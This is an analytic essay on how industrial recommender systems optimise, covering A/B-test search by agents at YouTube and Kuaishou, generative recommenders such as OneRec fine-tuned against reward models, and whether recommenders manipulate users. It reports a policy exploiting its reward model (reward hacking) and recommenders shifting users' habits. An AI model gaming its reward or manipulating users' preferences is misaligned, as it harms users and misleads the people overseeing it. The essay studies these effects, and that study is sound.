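In this example the feedback loop changes the viewer, but less than deliberate optimization would, though this is not a general rule. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that in some problems the only stable point maximizes the system's own measure of error. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) nevertheless describes stability as a common substitute for the optimum, because stability is easier to reach and the main methods require only retraining.

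Exploration affects the two processes differently. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) models users whose interests drift to extremes as they respond to recommendations. Accurate predictions often speed up this drift. The best remedies the paper finds are continuous random exploration and a steadily growing pool of items. When the model is trained on a long-term label, exploration also supplies examples from which it can learn that shifting users' interests raises that label.

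*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites a proposal to define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. This definition suggests how to tell the processes apart. Suppose habituated users watched a hook for 1 minute instead of 6. The retraining process with a three-visit label would then leave casual users alone, because habituating them would no longer raise the label's value. Suppose instead that casual users watched a hook for 3 minutes. A ranker with an immediate label would show them hooks and habituate them, whether they later watched for 6 minutes or for 1.

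## A/B tests and long-term holdouts as a second optimizer

When a change to a recommender wins its A/B test, the changed version becomes the baseline for the next test. By repeating this over years, companies search through possible recommenders, scoring each by how live users respond. The process resembles population-based training, which replaces weak learners with copies of strong ones.

A/B tests can measure outcomes that are very hard to learn from individual recommendations. An experiment only requires counting how many people in each group came back, without working out which of hundreds of videos brought each person back. A metric that takes a month to measure can still be used, though it delays the decision.

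### Scoring a version

A company rarely judges a test by one number. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRecTune*, describe how Google tunes Discover, its feed of articles and videos, and they write the goal as

maximize M₁ + … + Mₙ, provided that Mⱼ ≥ bⱼ for every secondary metric j

The company wants to raise the first n metrics. The others are guardrails, which a change must not push below a baseline b. Agents built on Gemini propose new weights for combining the ranker's predictions, and the weights are compared in live tests to find the best ones. The system thus searches for the kind of number that X's engineers set by hand. New weights in the ranking stage raised Discover's two engagement metrics by 0.62% and 0.19%. The paper names long-term retention among the goals but reports results only for engagement and diversity.

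Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, a system for shopping recommendations at Kuaishou, use a formula that allows trade-offs:

U = Σ wⱼ·ρⱼ·Δⱼ − λ·Σ wₖ·max(0, −ρₖ·Δₖ)

The first sum covers the core metrics and the second covers the guardrails. Δ is the measured change, ρ is the confidence in the result on a scale from 0 to 1, w is the metric's importance, and λ sets the penalty for harm. Suppose sales rise by 1% with a confidence of 0.8, watch time falls by 0.2% with a confidence of 0.5, both weights are 1 and λ is 5. The version scores 0.8 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.3, so it still counts as an improvement.

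The Kuaishou system arranges successive tests as a tree. Each new version branches from the one it modifies, and its siblings are other modifications of that same version. The agent makes small adjustments along promising branches. When a branch stops improving, it searches a library of past experiments for a different idea. Jiang and colleagues report that the system raised the value of sales by 4.8% without lowering any guardrail metric.

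### YouTube's self-evolving ranker

The 2026 YouTube paper by Wang and colleagues describes such a search in the most detail. The upper level of their two-level formula selects the configuration Φ that does best on the north-star metric, and the search automates this selection.

Two agents search for Φ. Both read from and write to a journal that lists every configuration tried, its score on stored data and any live results. The offline agent runs every five minutes to propose changes, start training jobs or score finished models. It is split into three specialized roles because the language model began to make up details when given the whole codebase at once.

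Two of these roles propose new optimizers (the rules that adjust a model's weights during training) and new network architectures. They can compare candidates by training loss because all candidates predict the same target. The third role rewrites the reward, which changes the target, so it can't compare candidates this way. For example, a model trained to predict only clicks has a lower loss than one trained to predict clicks and satisfaction, because its task is easier. The agent therefore starts by querying user logs, for example to check whether people watch shared videos for longer. It then writes a new reward, trains a model on it and measures something independent of the reward, such as how well the model's predictions correlate with long watches.

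The online agent runs once a day. It ranks all candidates by their expected live performance, starts tests for those that enter the top group and ends tests for those that drop out. Its instructions list the north-star metrics in order of importance and include guardrails, such as letting some other metric rise by no more than 1%. Human engineers supply the initial research idea and review the results at the end.

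| Change found by the agents | YouTube-level metric (95% interval) | Metric for the watch page |
|---|---|---|
| Different optimizer | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% |
| Training four times faster | −0.01% (−0.05 to 0.03) | +0.06% |
| Training twice as fast again | +0.01% (−0.03 to 0.05) | +0.09% |
| New gated architecture | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% |
| Refinement of that architecture | −0.02% (−0.05 to 0.01) | +0.12% |
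| New reward | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% |
| New settings for the reward | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% |

Four of the seven changes clearly raised the YouTube-level metric. The company tracks both levels because a page can improve its own numbers without any detectable gain for the whole service, as happened with the refined architecture. The agents also worked on a second part of YouTube, where a new architecture raised the local metric by 1.10% and the YouTube-level metric by 0.08%.

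The two reward changes matter most for the question of horizon because they change the ranker's objective. The new reward multiplies the old one by a factor that reflects whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. Wang and colleagues omit the details of that factor from the published formula. For the new settings, the agents relied entirely on live tests, with no offline score. They found values for four settings in two weeks, after engineers had spent months looking for a combination that would improve both metrics.

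In a separate offline comparison on choosing an optimizer, agents given the full history of earlier results, sorted by score, found much better configurations than agents given none. Without an explicit instruction to innovate, agents tended to make trivial adjustments, such as changing a learning rate from 0.1 to 0.11.

On average, the agents' changes beat 73% of recent manual launches on the page's own metric and 64% on the YouTube-level metric. This shows that the agents can compete with engineers, but not that their typical idea is better. The agents ran on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten for the human workflow, and the more candidates a team tries, the better its best ones will look. Wang and colleagues don't report how many live tests preceded the seven changes.

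### How much selection really gains

Suppose a company tests 100 changes. The true effects on a metric and the measurement errors both average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1%. Measured effects then have a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.141%. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the change with the best result shows a measured gain of about 0.35%. Since half of the variance is noise, its true gain is on average half of that, or about 0.18%.

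Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse. The search is still useful, because a 0.18% gain is far better than a random change, which gains nothing on average. The table shows what happens when the company runs more tests or more precise ones.

| Changes tested | Standard deviation of error | Apparent gain of the winner | True gain of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.22% | 0.11% |
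| 100 | 0.1% | 0.35% | 0.18% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.46% | 0.23% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 0.28% | 0.22% |

Running ten times as many tests raises the true gain from 0.18% to 0.23%. Halving the standard error raises it almost as much and requires only four times as many users per test. Agents that make it easier to propose ideas therefore help less than one might expect from the number of extra ideas, unless the company can also measure the results more precisely.

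The intervals in the YouTube table imply standard errors of about 0.02%. If the true effects of the tested changes average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.03%, a measured gain of 0.06% corresponds to a true gain of about 0.04%. The paper doesn't give the actual spread of effects, so this calculation only indicates the scale.

### How many tests companies run

Kuaishou's *AgentX* (2026) describes agents that propose changes, write the code and evaluate live tests. In three weeks they produced 374 ideas, of which 106 passed a review and 100 reached live users. Ten were good enough to launch, eight of them in the main feed. Each of three agent systems ran about 12 tests at a time, compared with 1.5 for an engineer working by hand.

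The eight changes to the main feed raised the time people spent in the app by a total of 0.561%, or about 0.07% each. Some of these gains may be due to chance. If the company accepted any positive result at the usual 5% significance level, about 2 of the 95 main-feed tests would pass even if none of the changes had any effect. *AgentX* also requires a minimum effect, which would lower that number. Engineers' ideas succeeded almost twice as often as the agents' (5.1% compared with 2.7%), so the agents' advantage came from testing more ideas.

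*AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes a similar system for DASHEN, a gaming-community app owned by the Chinese company NetEase. Over several months, the system's agents completed 1,586 evaluations on stored data. Nine launch reviews recorded gains with live users, but the paper gives no confidence intervals for these gains.

| Service | Search effort | Reported successes | Size of a success |
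|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, two surfaces | About 100 experiments a week | 9 changes | −0.02% to +0.08% on the YouTube-level metric |
| Kuaishou main feed | 95 live tests in three weeks | 8 launchable changes | About +0.07% app time on average |
| DASHEN | 1,586 offline evaluations | 9 launch reviews | From no reported change to +1.7% viewing time |
| Google Discover | Not reported | 3 tuning tasks | +0.19% to +0.90% engagement |

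The metrics differ, so the figures in the last column aren't comparable across systems. At YouTube and Kuaishou, a successful change typically moves the main metric by less than 0.1%. Experimentation on services of that size is powerful because small gains accumulate. For example, a hundred true gains of 0.05% would add about 5%.

Some systems, such as *RecHarness* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026), search on stored data and use live users only for a final test. In a seven-day test on short-video advertising, the selected candidate raised revenue by 0.534%. Because the live test only confirms one finished choice, it exerts much less optimization pressure than a test that scores every step of the search.

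### When luck becomes the baseline

A lucky result can do more harm when later tests build on it. In AutoLR, the agents train a proposed model once and compute a score from click and watch-time measures on stored data. If the score rises enough and no protected metric gets worse, the proposal becomes the new baseline. About 70 of the 1,586 evaluations led to a new baseline.

Zhang and colleagues found that the middle half of all measured differences spanned about 0.0012, close to a reference threshold of 0.001. Because that spread includes both real differences and noise, we can't tell from it how many of the accepted changes were spurious. The software could have raised the threshold to allow for noise, but that feature was switched off, and a single run was enough to accept a change.

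The "KEEP ratchet" is the risk that a recorded baseline rises through noise alone. If engineers retrain an unchanged model 100 times and record a new baseline whenever a run beats the previous record, small random differences between runs will push the record to about 2.5 standard deviations above the model's true level. A chart of the baseline would show steady progress although nothing had improved. In AutoLR, engineers still choose which candidates go to live tests and approve each launch, so the immediate harm is a misdirected search.

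The obvious remedy is to repeat a test before building on it. In the example with 100 changes, a second test of the apparent winner would show 0.18% on average, because its errors are new. Gao, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *DualEvolve*, instead measure the noise before the search starts. A candidate replaces the baseline only if its gain exceeds

δ · [1 + λ·max(0, ρ − 1)]

where δ is the noise threshold and ρ is the candidate's training cost divided by the baseline's. With λ = 0.5, a model that costs twice as much to train has to gain 1.5 times the threshold. Gao and colleagues tested this only on public datasets.

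### Holdouts and slow effects

A long-term holdout measures the combined effect of a series of launches. The company keeps a small group of users on, say, January's version and compares them in July with everyone else. If ten rounds of testing each selected a winner like the one above, the gains estimated in the individual tests would add up to 3.5%, but the holdout would show about 1.8%. A holdout also captures effects that take months to develop and changes that work well alone but badly together.

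The comparison is precise enough to measure the total effect of the changes, but not the effect of each one. If an ordinary test with 10% of users in each group has an error of 0.02%, a 1% holdout compared with everyone else has an error of about 0.045%. That error is small relative to a total gain of 1.5% from 30 changes, but almost as large as the average gain of 0.05% per change. If the July result is disappointing, the engineers can't tell from it which of the 30 changes to undo.

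A holdout therefore has a long horizon but exerts little optimization pressure. It yields one result every six months, while ordinary tests yield hundreds. It can still change what later tests optimize for if managers respond to a bad result by choosing a different north-star metric.

Long-term holdouts keep some users from getting real improvements, such as the safeguard in TikTok's backtest, and leave fewer parameters free for other tests. At Kuaishou, 64.7% of the 268 rejected ideas failed because a holdout, another running experiment or a different part of the traffic system already controlled the parameter the agents wanted to change.

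Short and long tests of the same change can lead to opposite conclusions. Google studied this in search advertising, where people who see too many poor ads learn to ignore them, an effect called ads blindness. Suppose a page shows 10% more ads, and clicks on ads rise by 10% in the first week. Over several months, users become 12% less likely to click any given ad, so total clicks end up about 3% below their original level (1.10 × 0.88 ≈ 0.97). At Facebook, sending fewer notifications reduced visits at first but increased them in the longer run. In Kuaishou's test of RLUR, the gain kept growing for about 100 days, so a short test would have underestimated it.

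Experimenters can separate a version's immediate effect from any lasting change in users by giving both groups the same version at the end of the test. In the ads example, the group that saw more ads would still click less on an identical page, which shows that its members had changed. The same design could test whether a feed alters people's tastes, but a recommender that uses each user's history would still show the two groups different items, because their histories now differ. To isolate the change in the users, the company would have to show both groups the same items for a while.

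### Forecasting the result of a test

Companies often cannot wait six months for a decision. The surrogate index, a method from the economist Susan Athey and her co-authors, combines several early measurements into a forecast of the later outcome. Engineers first use historical data to fit a function

h(s) = the average long-term outcome Y among people whose early behaviour was s

They then run the new test briefly, calculate h for every user in both groups, and take the difference between the two groups' averages as the estimated long-term effect.

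Suppose that in past data each extra active day in the first two weeks is associated with three more active days over the following six months, and each extra save with 0.1 more. A new version raises early active days by 0.02 per person and the number of saves by 0.1 per person. The forecast is 3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.07 extra active days per person over those six months.

The forecast assumes that the new version affects long-term outcomes only through the measured early behaviour (the surrogacy assumption) and that the historical relationship between the two still holds. A version that promotes misleading headlines might bring people back more often for two weeks while they gradually lose trust in the service, and the extra visits would still raise the index.

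*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* checks the method against Netflix's past experiments, comparing forecasts from the first 14 days with effects measured after 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion in about 95% of cases, but the forecasts identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that the 63-day results would have supported launching. The second result is a better measure of how useful the index is for finding changes worth launching, because high agreement is easier to reach when most changes have no detectable effect. Sixty-three days is also much shorter than the time over which habits or tastes might change.

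Judging experiments by a surrogate involves less optimization than training on it, because a company compares far fewer versions than a training procedure does. Selection still favours versions that the index overrates. In the earlier arithmetic, the error could come from a faulty forecast as easily as from chance, and the winner would fall short by just as much. Testing on more users reduces chance errors but doesn't correct a forecast that is wrong for a particular kind of change.

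### What this search can find

Choosing the best of 100 versions conveys at most log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits. A thousand such choices convey fewer than 7,000 bits, enough to specify a few hundred numbers at ordinary precision. Engineers add their own knowledge when they decide what to test, but selection alone doesn't provide enough information to specify a separate strategy for each of a billion users.

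A/B testing can, however, select the objective for a much more powerful optimizer. A new reward may take only ten lines of code, and an A/B test can show that it increases visits over the next month. The ranker then fits millions of parameters to that reward and applies it to each user separately. Because the experiment accounts for the longer horizon, model training only has to fit the detail.

Selection also changes things that nobody measures. Suppose the company in the earlier example cares about total viewing. Changes that increase viewing also tend to increase late-night use, with a correlation of 0.3. If effects on late-night use also have a standard deviation of 0.1%, each winner raises it by about 0.3 × 0.18% = 0.05%. A hundred such launches would raise it by about 5%, although no engineer intended this and no model predicted it. The company could stop the drift by making late-night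 use a guardrail metric, but it would have to check the total change across launches, because a rise of 0.05% is too small for most single tests to detect.

The tests miss some effects because users influence one another. If a new version sends more viewers to small creators, those creators may post more, and people in the control group will see their videos too. The difference between the groups then understates the effect. A test on 1% of users may also be too small for creators to notice, so they respond only after the launch. Shared training data cause a similar problem, because the control group's model can learn from what the test group watched. *AgentX* runs experiments on separate groups of users to keep the experiments from contaminating each other, but people in different groups can still affect one another through the content they share.

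Human judgement also limits the search. Google requires a person to review each proposed Discover test before it starts, and NetEase's engineers decide which candidates to test live and which to launch. Kuaishou blocks any change that severely harms a guardrail metric and sends changes that cause moderate harm to human reviewers, who can still approve them if the gain is large enough. Its system also combines several business goals into one score so that a single falling metric doesn't automatically stop a launch.

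## Generative recommenders trained on reward models

The recommenders described so far score existing candidates and sort them. Since 2024, several companies have deployed generative recommenders, in which a transformer produces the identifier of the next item much as a language model produces the next word. X's ranker still scores posts that other components have found, so it is not a generative recommender. Engineers usually train a generative recommender to imitate logged behaviour, then fine-tune it against a reward using methods developed for chatbots.

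Meta's HSTU, which Zhai, Liao and colleagues introduced in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024), made the idea prominent by modelling a user's history as one long sequence, as a language model does with text. It kept a conventional identifier for every item. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) credits TIGER with the short codes that most later systems use instead.

### Turning videos into codes

A language model chooses among perhaps 100,000 words. In the conference talk *Teaching Gemini to Speak YouTube*, Tandon (2025) put YouTube's library at 20 billion videos, with millions more added every day. No model can learn a separate word for each video, so engineers give each one a semantic ID, a short series of codes based on its content.

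The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) explains how Kuaishou turns each video into three codes. A model condenses the video's caption, tags, speech, on-screen text, cover and five frames into an embedding. Training pulls together the embeddings of videos that the same people tend to watch. The system then groups the embeddings into 8,192 clusters, and each video's cluster number is its first code. To get the second code, the system subtracts the cluster's centre from each embedding and clusters the remainders. It repeats this step for the third.

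Suppose an embedding is the single number 7.3 and the first set of centres is 0, 5 and 10. The nearest centre is 5, which leaves a remainder of 2.3. If the next centres are −2, 0 and 2, the nearest is 2, which leaves 0.3 for the third code to approximate. Each code refines the approximation, so two volleyball videos may share their first codes and differ only in the last.

Three codes allow about 550 billion combinations. A new video gets codes that the model has already learned from similar videos, whereas a ranker like Monolith starts with no embedding for it. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a Kuaishou test in which 34% of the items to be predicted had identifiers that never occurred in the training data, but only 12% had unfamiliar semantic IDs.

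### Imitating the log

OneRec reads the user's profile, their last 20 videos, 256 videos they engaged with strongly and a compressed history of up to 100,000 more. Given this information u, it learns to predict the three codes of a video from the log by minimizing

L = −[log P(s₁|u) + log P(s₂|u, s₁) + log P(s₃|u, s₁, s₂)]

The model uses beam search to recommend videos. It keeps the most probable first codes, extends each with the most probable second codes, and does the same for the third. This produces 512 videos per request. Each sequence of codes identifies a single video, not a plan for what the user should watch over the next hour.

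Larger models imitate better, but with diminishing returns. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) gives an average loss per code of 3.27 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 3.19 for one with 8 billion. Over all three codes, these losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 1 in 18,000 and 1 in 14,000 for the logged video. As model size increases on the same data, the fitted curve levels off at a loss of 3.13 per code, or about 1 in 12,000 for the video.

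Imitation is also limited by the logged data, at any scale. Kuaishou's older system selected the logged videos, so a model that imitated them perfectly would reproduce that system's selection patterns. Kuaishou's engineers give this as their reason for adding a reward.

### How the reward model combines behaviours

OneRec's reward, the P-Score, comes from a neural network that takes a user and a video and produces a number p between 0 and 1. Parts of the network learn to predict separate behaviours, such as clicks, long views and likes. The last part combines what they have learned, and its training loss compares the same p with every recorded behaviour:

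L = −Σ wₖ · [yₖ·log p + (1 − yₖ)·log(1 − p)]

Here yₖ is 1 if the user did behaviour k and 0 otherwise, and engineers choose the weights wₖ. The paper presents the P-Score as a replacement for the usual weighted sum of predictions, whose hand-set weights it describes as inaccurate and impersonal.

The difference is smaller than it seems. If qₖ is the true probability of behaviour k for this user and video, the average loss is lowest at

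p = Σ wₖ·qₖ / Σ wₖ

Suppose long views, likes and comments have weights of 1, 2 and 5 and probabilities of 50%, 4% and 1%. The best p is (0.50 + 0.08 + 0.05)/8 = 0.079. A perfectly trained P-Score is therefore a weighted average of the predicted probabilities, so it ranks videos exactly as a weighted sum with the same weights would. A real network won't fit perfectly and may depart from this average in useful ways. But the published loss uses the same weights for everyone, so personalisation comes mainly from the predictions, as in an ordinary ranker.

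### The fine-tuning step

For a random 1% of users, OneRec generates 512 videos each and the reward model scores them all. The system converts each reward rᵢ into an advantage, which measures how the video compares with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Three videos with rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 get advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Training then maximizes the average over the group of

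min[ρᵢ·Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ]

so the loss is the negative of this average. The ratio ρᵢ is π(oᵢ|u)/π′(oᵢ|u), where π is the current model's probability of generating video oᵢ for user u. The denominator is close to the probability at the time the model generated the video:

π′ = max[π_old, π/(1 + ε + δ)]

with the π inside the brackets treated as a constant. The "clip" function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. For a video with a positive advantage, the incentive to raise its probability disappears once ρ exceeds 1 + ε, which prevents large jumps.

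When the advantage is negative and ρ is large, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so a video that has become five times as probable since the model generated it would produce a very large update. The special denominator is meant to prevent this. With δ = 0.1, as at Kuaishou, and an ε of, say, 0.2, the ratio can never exceed 1.3. Kuaishou's engineers call the method Early Clipped GRPO, after the language-model method it modifies. They omit the usual penalty for drifting away from the pre-trained model because OneRec continues to learn from the live log at the same time, which keeps it stable.

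### Gains from training and from selection

Kuaishou tested OneRec for a week on 5% of the traffic in its main app and in Kuaishou Lite. One version showed the videos the fine-tuned model generated. The other used the reward model to select which of the generated videos to show.

| Change from the older system | OneRec alone | OneRec with selection |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app, main / Lite | +0.01% / +0.06% | +0.54% / +1.24% |
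| Likes, main / Lite | −2.00% / −2.64% | +2.43% / +1.49% |
| Comments, main / Lite | −1.56% / −2.23% | +5.27% / +3.20% |
| Seven-day lifetime, main / Lite | Not reported | +0.05% / +0.08% |

Kuaishou measures retention by seven-day lifetime (LT7) and treats a change of 0.01% as significant. Matching a mature system with one model is an achievement, especially at about a tenth of the operating cost. But nearly all the gain in app time came with the selection step, in which a second model scores 512 candidates generated by the first. This arrangement is much like the candidate generator and ranker that OneRec was supposed to replace.

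The benefits of fine-tuning and of selecting from more candidates partly overlap. In a separate series of tests, with the predicted chance of a view as the reward, fine-tuning added 0.49% to app time when the model generated 32 videos per request, 0.38% with 128 and only 0.09% with 512. The fine-tuned model places good videos nearer the top, which matters less if the system searches deep into the list. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning has a hidden drawback of this kind, because a model that orders its top few items better may supply a worse pool of several hundred for another model to rank. With the P-Score as the reward, fine-tuning raised app time by 0.26% in the main app and 0.22% in Lite.

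After the test, Kuaishou extended OneRec to about 25% of all requests in the two apps, and to every request in its local-services business, where OneRec had raised the value of sales by 21% during the test. The 25% may not be typical requests. An appendix to the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* describes them as "degraded traffic" and contrasts them with a test with caching switched off, which suggests that OneRec took over requests the older system would otherwise have answered from stored results. By February 2026, OneRec-V2 was Kuaishou's production baseline, according to *PIT* (2026), a paper on a tokenization method tested there for 24 days.

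### When the policy exploits its reward

A reward model only approximates what users do, and a policy trained against it can find videos that the reward model overrates, a problem called reward hacking. Kuaishou's engineers suspected a mild case when they compared training on videos from the fixed pre-trained model with training on videos from the current policy as it improved. The second method raised the predicted reward by 5.6%, but the gain in app time over the older system went only from 1.51% to 1.56%. Predicted reward and app time have different scales, so this gap does not prove reward hacking, but watch time also rose by less than 1%.

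Fine-tuning also caused the model to generate IDs that matched no video. Most possible IDs are invalid in this way, and the pre-trained model had learned to avoid them. But lowering the probability of low-reward videos made many valid IDs as improbable as invalid ones, until more than half of the generated IDs were invalid. The engineers added a second reward for valid IDs. They first applied it to the five most probable of 128 generated IDs, and the model soon made those five valid while the validity of the rest fell again. Applying it to five random IDs instead raised overall validity to 95% and increased time spent in the app by 0.13%.

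Without filters, OneRec also showed many more clips from content farms, accounts that mostly repackage other people's videos. The engineers set a maximum share for such clips and multiplied their reward by a factor below 1 whenever the share exceeded it. Exposure to the clips fell by 9.59%, while app time and watch time remained stable. The reward model still rated the clips highly, but the engineers overrode its scores with their own rule, much as X's engineers adjust scores by hand.

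For the second version, Kuaishou replaced the reward model with recorded behaviour. The system compares how long a user played a video with how long the same user played earlier videos of similar length. If the new viewing lasted at least as long as 18 of 20 earlier ones, the score is 0.9. The top quarter of scores in each training batch count as +1, any video the user marked with "dislike" counts as −1, and the rest count as 0. The loss is

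−average of [π(o|u)/π′(o|u)]·A

where π′ is the larger of π_old and π for a positive example, and the larger of π_old and 1 − π for a negative one. This bound matters most for disliked videos that the model already considered unlikely. Most training examples came from the older system, which supplied no π_old, so the engineers used the current π in its place. For a code with a probability of 0.1%, the earlier loss would then scale the update by 1/0.001 = 1,000. The new one scales it by 1/0.999, or about 1.

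In live tests against the first version, the reward model and the recorded behaviour produced different feeds from the same new architecture.

| Change in the main app | Reward model | Recorded behaviour | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| App time | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
| Follows | +7.3% | +2.0% | +8.5% |

The P-Score rewards many kinds of interaction and the recorded signal mostly rewards viewing, so training on each increased the behavior it rewards. Real feedback prevents the policy from exploiting a model's prediction errors, but the policy can still learn to recommend content that people watch for a long time and aren't glad to have watched.

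It also made the policy's own data more useful. Comments in the main app fell by 5.0% when Kuaishou trained only on the older system's recommendations, but rose by 6.4% when it included OneRec's own recommendations and used about the same number of examples.

The most serious side effect was a drop in views of new videos, which appeared when Kuaishou sent all requests from a separate 1% group to the second version. These views fell by 45% in the main app and 37% in Lite, while comments in the main app rose by 29%. Semantic IDs let a model place a new video among similar ones, but a reward for long viewing gives it no credit for finding out whether an unknown video is good. The engineers call this a critical challenge and offer no solution in that report. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* addresses the general problem of competing objectives by training a separate policy for each, so that updates for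 one do not disturb the others.

### YouTube's version

According to Tandon, YouTube engineers take a version of Google's Gemini and train it to use semantic IDs as a second language. Some training examples pair a video's semantic ID with its title, creator or topics. Others list videos that a person watched, with a few hidden for the model to predict. The result is the Large Recommender Model, or LRM. PLUM, a 2025 paper from Google, also describes adapting pre-trained language models to industrial recommendation.

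The LRM can draw connections that YouTube's earlier system missed. For a viewer watching a men's Olympic race, the earlier system suggested more men's races, while the LRM used the viewer's profile and history to find women's races. Tandon found that the improvement was greatest for users YouTube knows little about. He declined to share any metrics, so outsiders can't compare the LRM's effect with OneRec's.

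At the time of the 2025 talk, YouTube had launched the LRM only for candidate generation and was still experimenting with it for ranking. Serving it was too expensive at first, but engineers cut the cost by more than 95%. They also tried removing the personal details so that they could compute good successors to popular videos in advance and look them up in a table. Unlike an ordinary language model, the LRM needs further training every few hours or days, because viewers expect to see a new music video recommended within hours of its release.

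Tandon's recipe has three steps: tokenize the videos, teach the model their codes, and train it for a specific task with prompts about the user. He did not mention a reward in any of these steps. A model trained only to fill in watched videos is optimized only to predict each log entry, whereas the reward for the 2018 REINFORCE generator counted viewing over several hours. But the LRM only proposes videos, and YouTube's ranker still sets their order.

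### What "preference alignment" means here

In recommendation, aligning a model with preferences mostly means using a reward computed from engagement, whereas in work on chatbots it usually involves asking people which answer they prefer. For example, the section on "user consumption preference alignment" in *HGenPush* (2026), a paper on choosing videos for push notifications, consists of a points table.

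| Behaviour | Points |
|---|---|
| Plays the video properly, visits the creator's page or lingers in the comments | +2 |
| Likes, follows, shares or comments | +1 |
| Leaves after a short play | −2 |
| Chooses "dislike" | −5 |
| Reports the video | −10 |

The engineers added these points because training on clicks alone had led to clickbait, which the table should reduce. But the table still scores what people do with a single video, and it gives more points for reading an argument in the comments than for a like.

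In advertising, "value" can mean value to the company. *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) describes a Kuaishou system that aligns generation with commercial value. The system applies the reward to partial codes, drops less valuable branches during beam search, and reranks the finished candidates.

Few systems use signals closer to what users say they want. OneRec's second version lets a "dislike" override long viewing, but most people never press the button. *KuaiLive-M3* (2026), a research dataset on live streaming, includes questionnaire answers that future models could use, but it is not a deployed reward. Tandon expects users to steer YouTube's recommendations by describing their goals in ordinary language, and said the company was experimenting with this. Such a system would need to preserve the model's ability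 to use English, which weakened in early versions as engineers trained it more heavily on video codes.

*Recommendation as Generation* (2026) generates the videos themselves. Its reward adds predicted feedback to recorded feedback, because recorded feedback is too sparse and slow to train on alone. Each video must also meet minimum levels of quality and fit with the user's interests. These minimums and a penalty for drifting from the starting model make it harder for the policy to exploit the predicted feedback. The main objective is still feedback on the video.

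### How far ahead these rewards look

| System | Reward in fine-tuning | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OneRec | Predicted views, likes and other behaviour | One video |
| OneRec-V2 | Play time compared with the user's past, dislikes | One video |
| OneReason | Match with items the user engaged with next, times variety | The next logged items |
| HGenPush | Points for behaviour | One video |
| Recommendation as Generation | Recorded and predicted feedback, with quality limits | One video |

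These systems use reinforcement learning, but most of their rewards concern a single video. OneRec scores each generated video separately and doesn't account for the user's state afterward, so its γ is effectively zero. Its horizon is much shorter than that of Kuaishou's RLUR, but the deployed second version has a billion parameters and can tailor its output to one person far more precisely than RLUR could with eight weights.

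Two design choices extend OneRec's horizon a little. As it keeps training on the live log, OneRec discards the half of the sessions with the shortest play time. If a session means a whole visit, this gives a video some credit for the other viewing in that visit. Kuaishou's engineers also chose play time as the reward for the second version because it correlates closely with app time and LT7. They acknowledge that this is a rule linking short-term to long-term returns, and that the model does not optimize long-term value directly.

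That reward compares each viewing with the same user's history, so a user who gradually watches everything for longer raises the standard for later videos. Once the history catches up, the average score returns to where it began. An optimizer that summed these scores over months would therefore gain little from a general increase in viewing, but it would gain a lot if it summed minutes instead.

The most recent member of the family, OneReason, writes out a chain of reasoning about the user's interests before it names an item. This could look like planning, but its reward is

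R = hit × (m − 1)/(K − 1)

where "hit" is 1 if the generated item is among those the user engaged with next in the log, K is the number of items generated from one chain of reasoning, and m is the number of different first codes among them. With K = 8 and five different first codes, a correct item earns 4/7, or 0.57. An item the user would have loved but never saw earns nothing, so even the reinforcement-learning stage rewards agreement with the log. The engineers also produced the example chains with the right answer in view, under instructions to write as if it were unknown. The chains helped only after fine-tuning. On one video test, the share of cases with a correct item among 64 guesses was 2.41% with reasoning and 2.08% without, whereas before fine-tuning reasoning had lowered it from 1.33% to 0.71%. Kuaishou has deployed the model in part of its local-services advertising, where it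 prepares candidates in advance because it is too slow to run on each request.

Rewards with longer horizons are available. *FlashEvaluator* (2026) scores whole lists at Kuaishou, so it can account for how videos affect one another. In a one-week test, it raised time per user by 0.142% and LT7 by 0.039%. Pinterest's reward for later saves would give a generative recommender a horizon of one visit. Wang and colleagues estimated that a Pinterest user who opens and saves a Pin from the home feed goes on to see 7.8 more screens on average, compared with 4.5 for a user who is only browsing the feed.

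Kuaishou considers retention in OneRec mainly when it runs A/B tests, where its main measures are app time and LT7. The second version of OneRec raised LT7 by a further 0.069% in the main app and 0.034% in Lite. The measures and baselines differ, but OneRec, with a much larger model and a reward that covers one video, seems to have raised retention by about as much as RLUR, which was built to optimize retention.

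## Whether manipulation requires a long-horizon optimizer

As OneRec's effect on retention suggests, a short horizon doesn't stop a recommender from affecting what people do next week. The charge of manipulation goes further, and combines three claims that need different evidence:

- The system changes its users' preferences, beliefs or habits.
- Its objective rewards it for changing them.
- Its training finds a strategy that does so.

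A system can change people without gaining anything from the change, and it can stand to gain without ever discovering how.

### Evidence for each claim

The claim that recommenders change people has the most direct support. In their 2022 paper on preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues cite experiments in which changing the displayed content affected people's moods, beliefs and preferences. Some studies of this kind are only loosely related to recommenders. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues note that some researchers studied artificially inflated ratings, which a recommender usually cannot choose to show.

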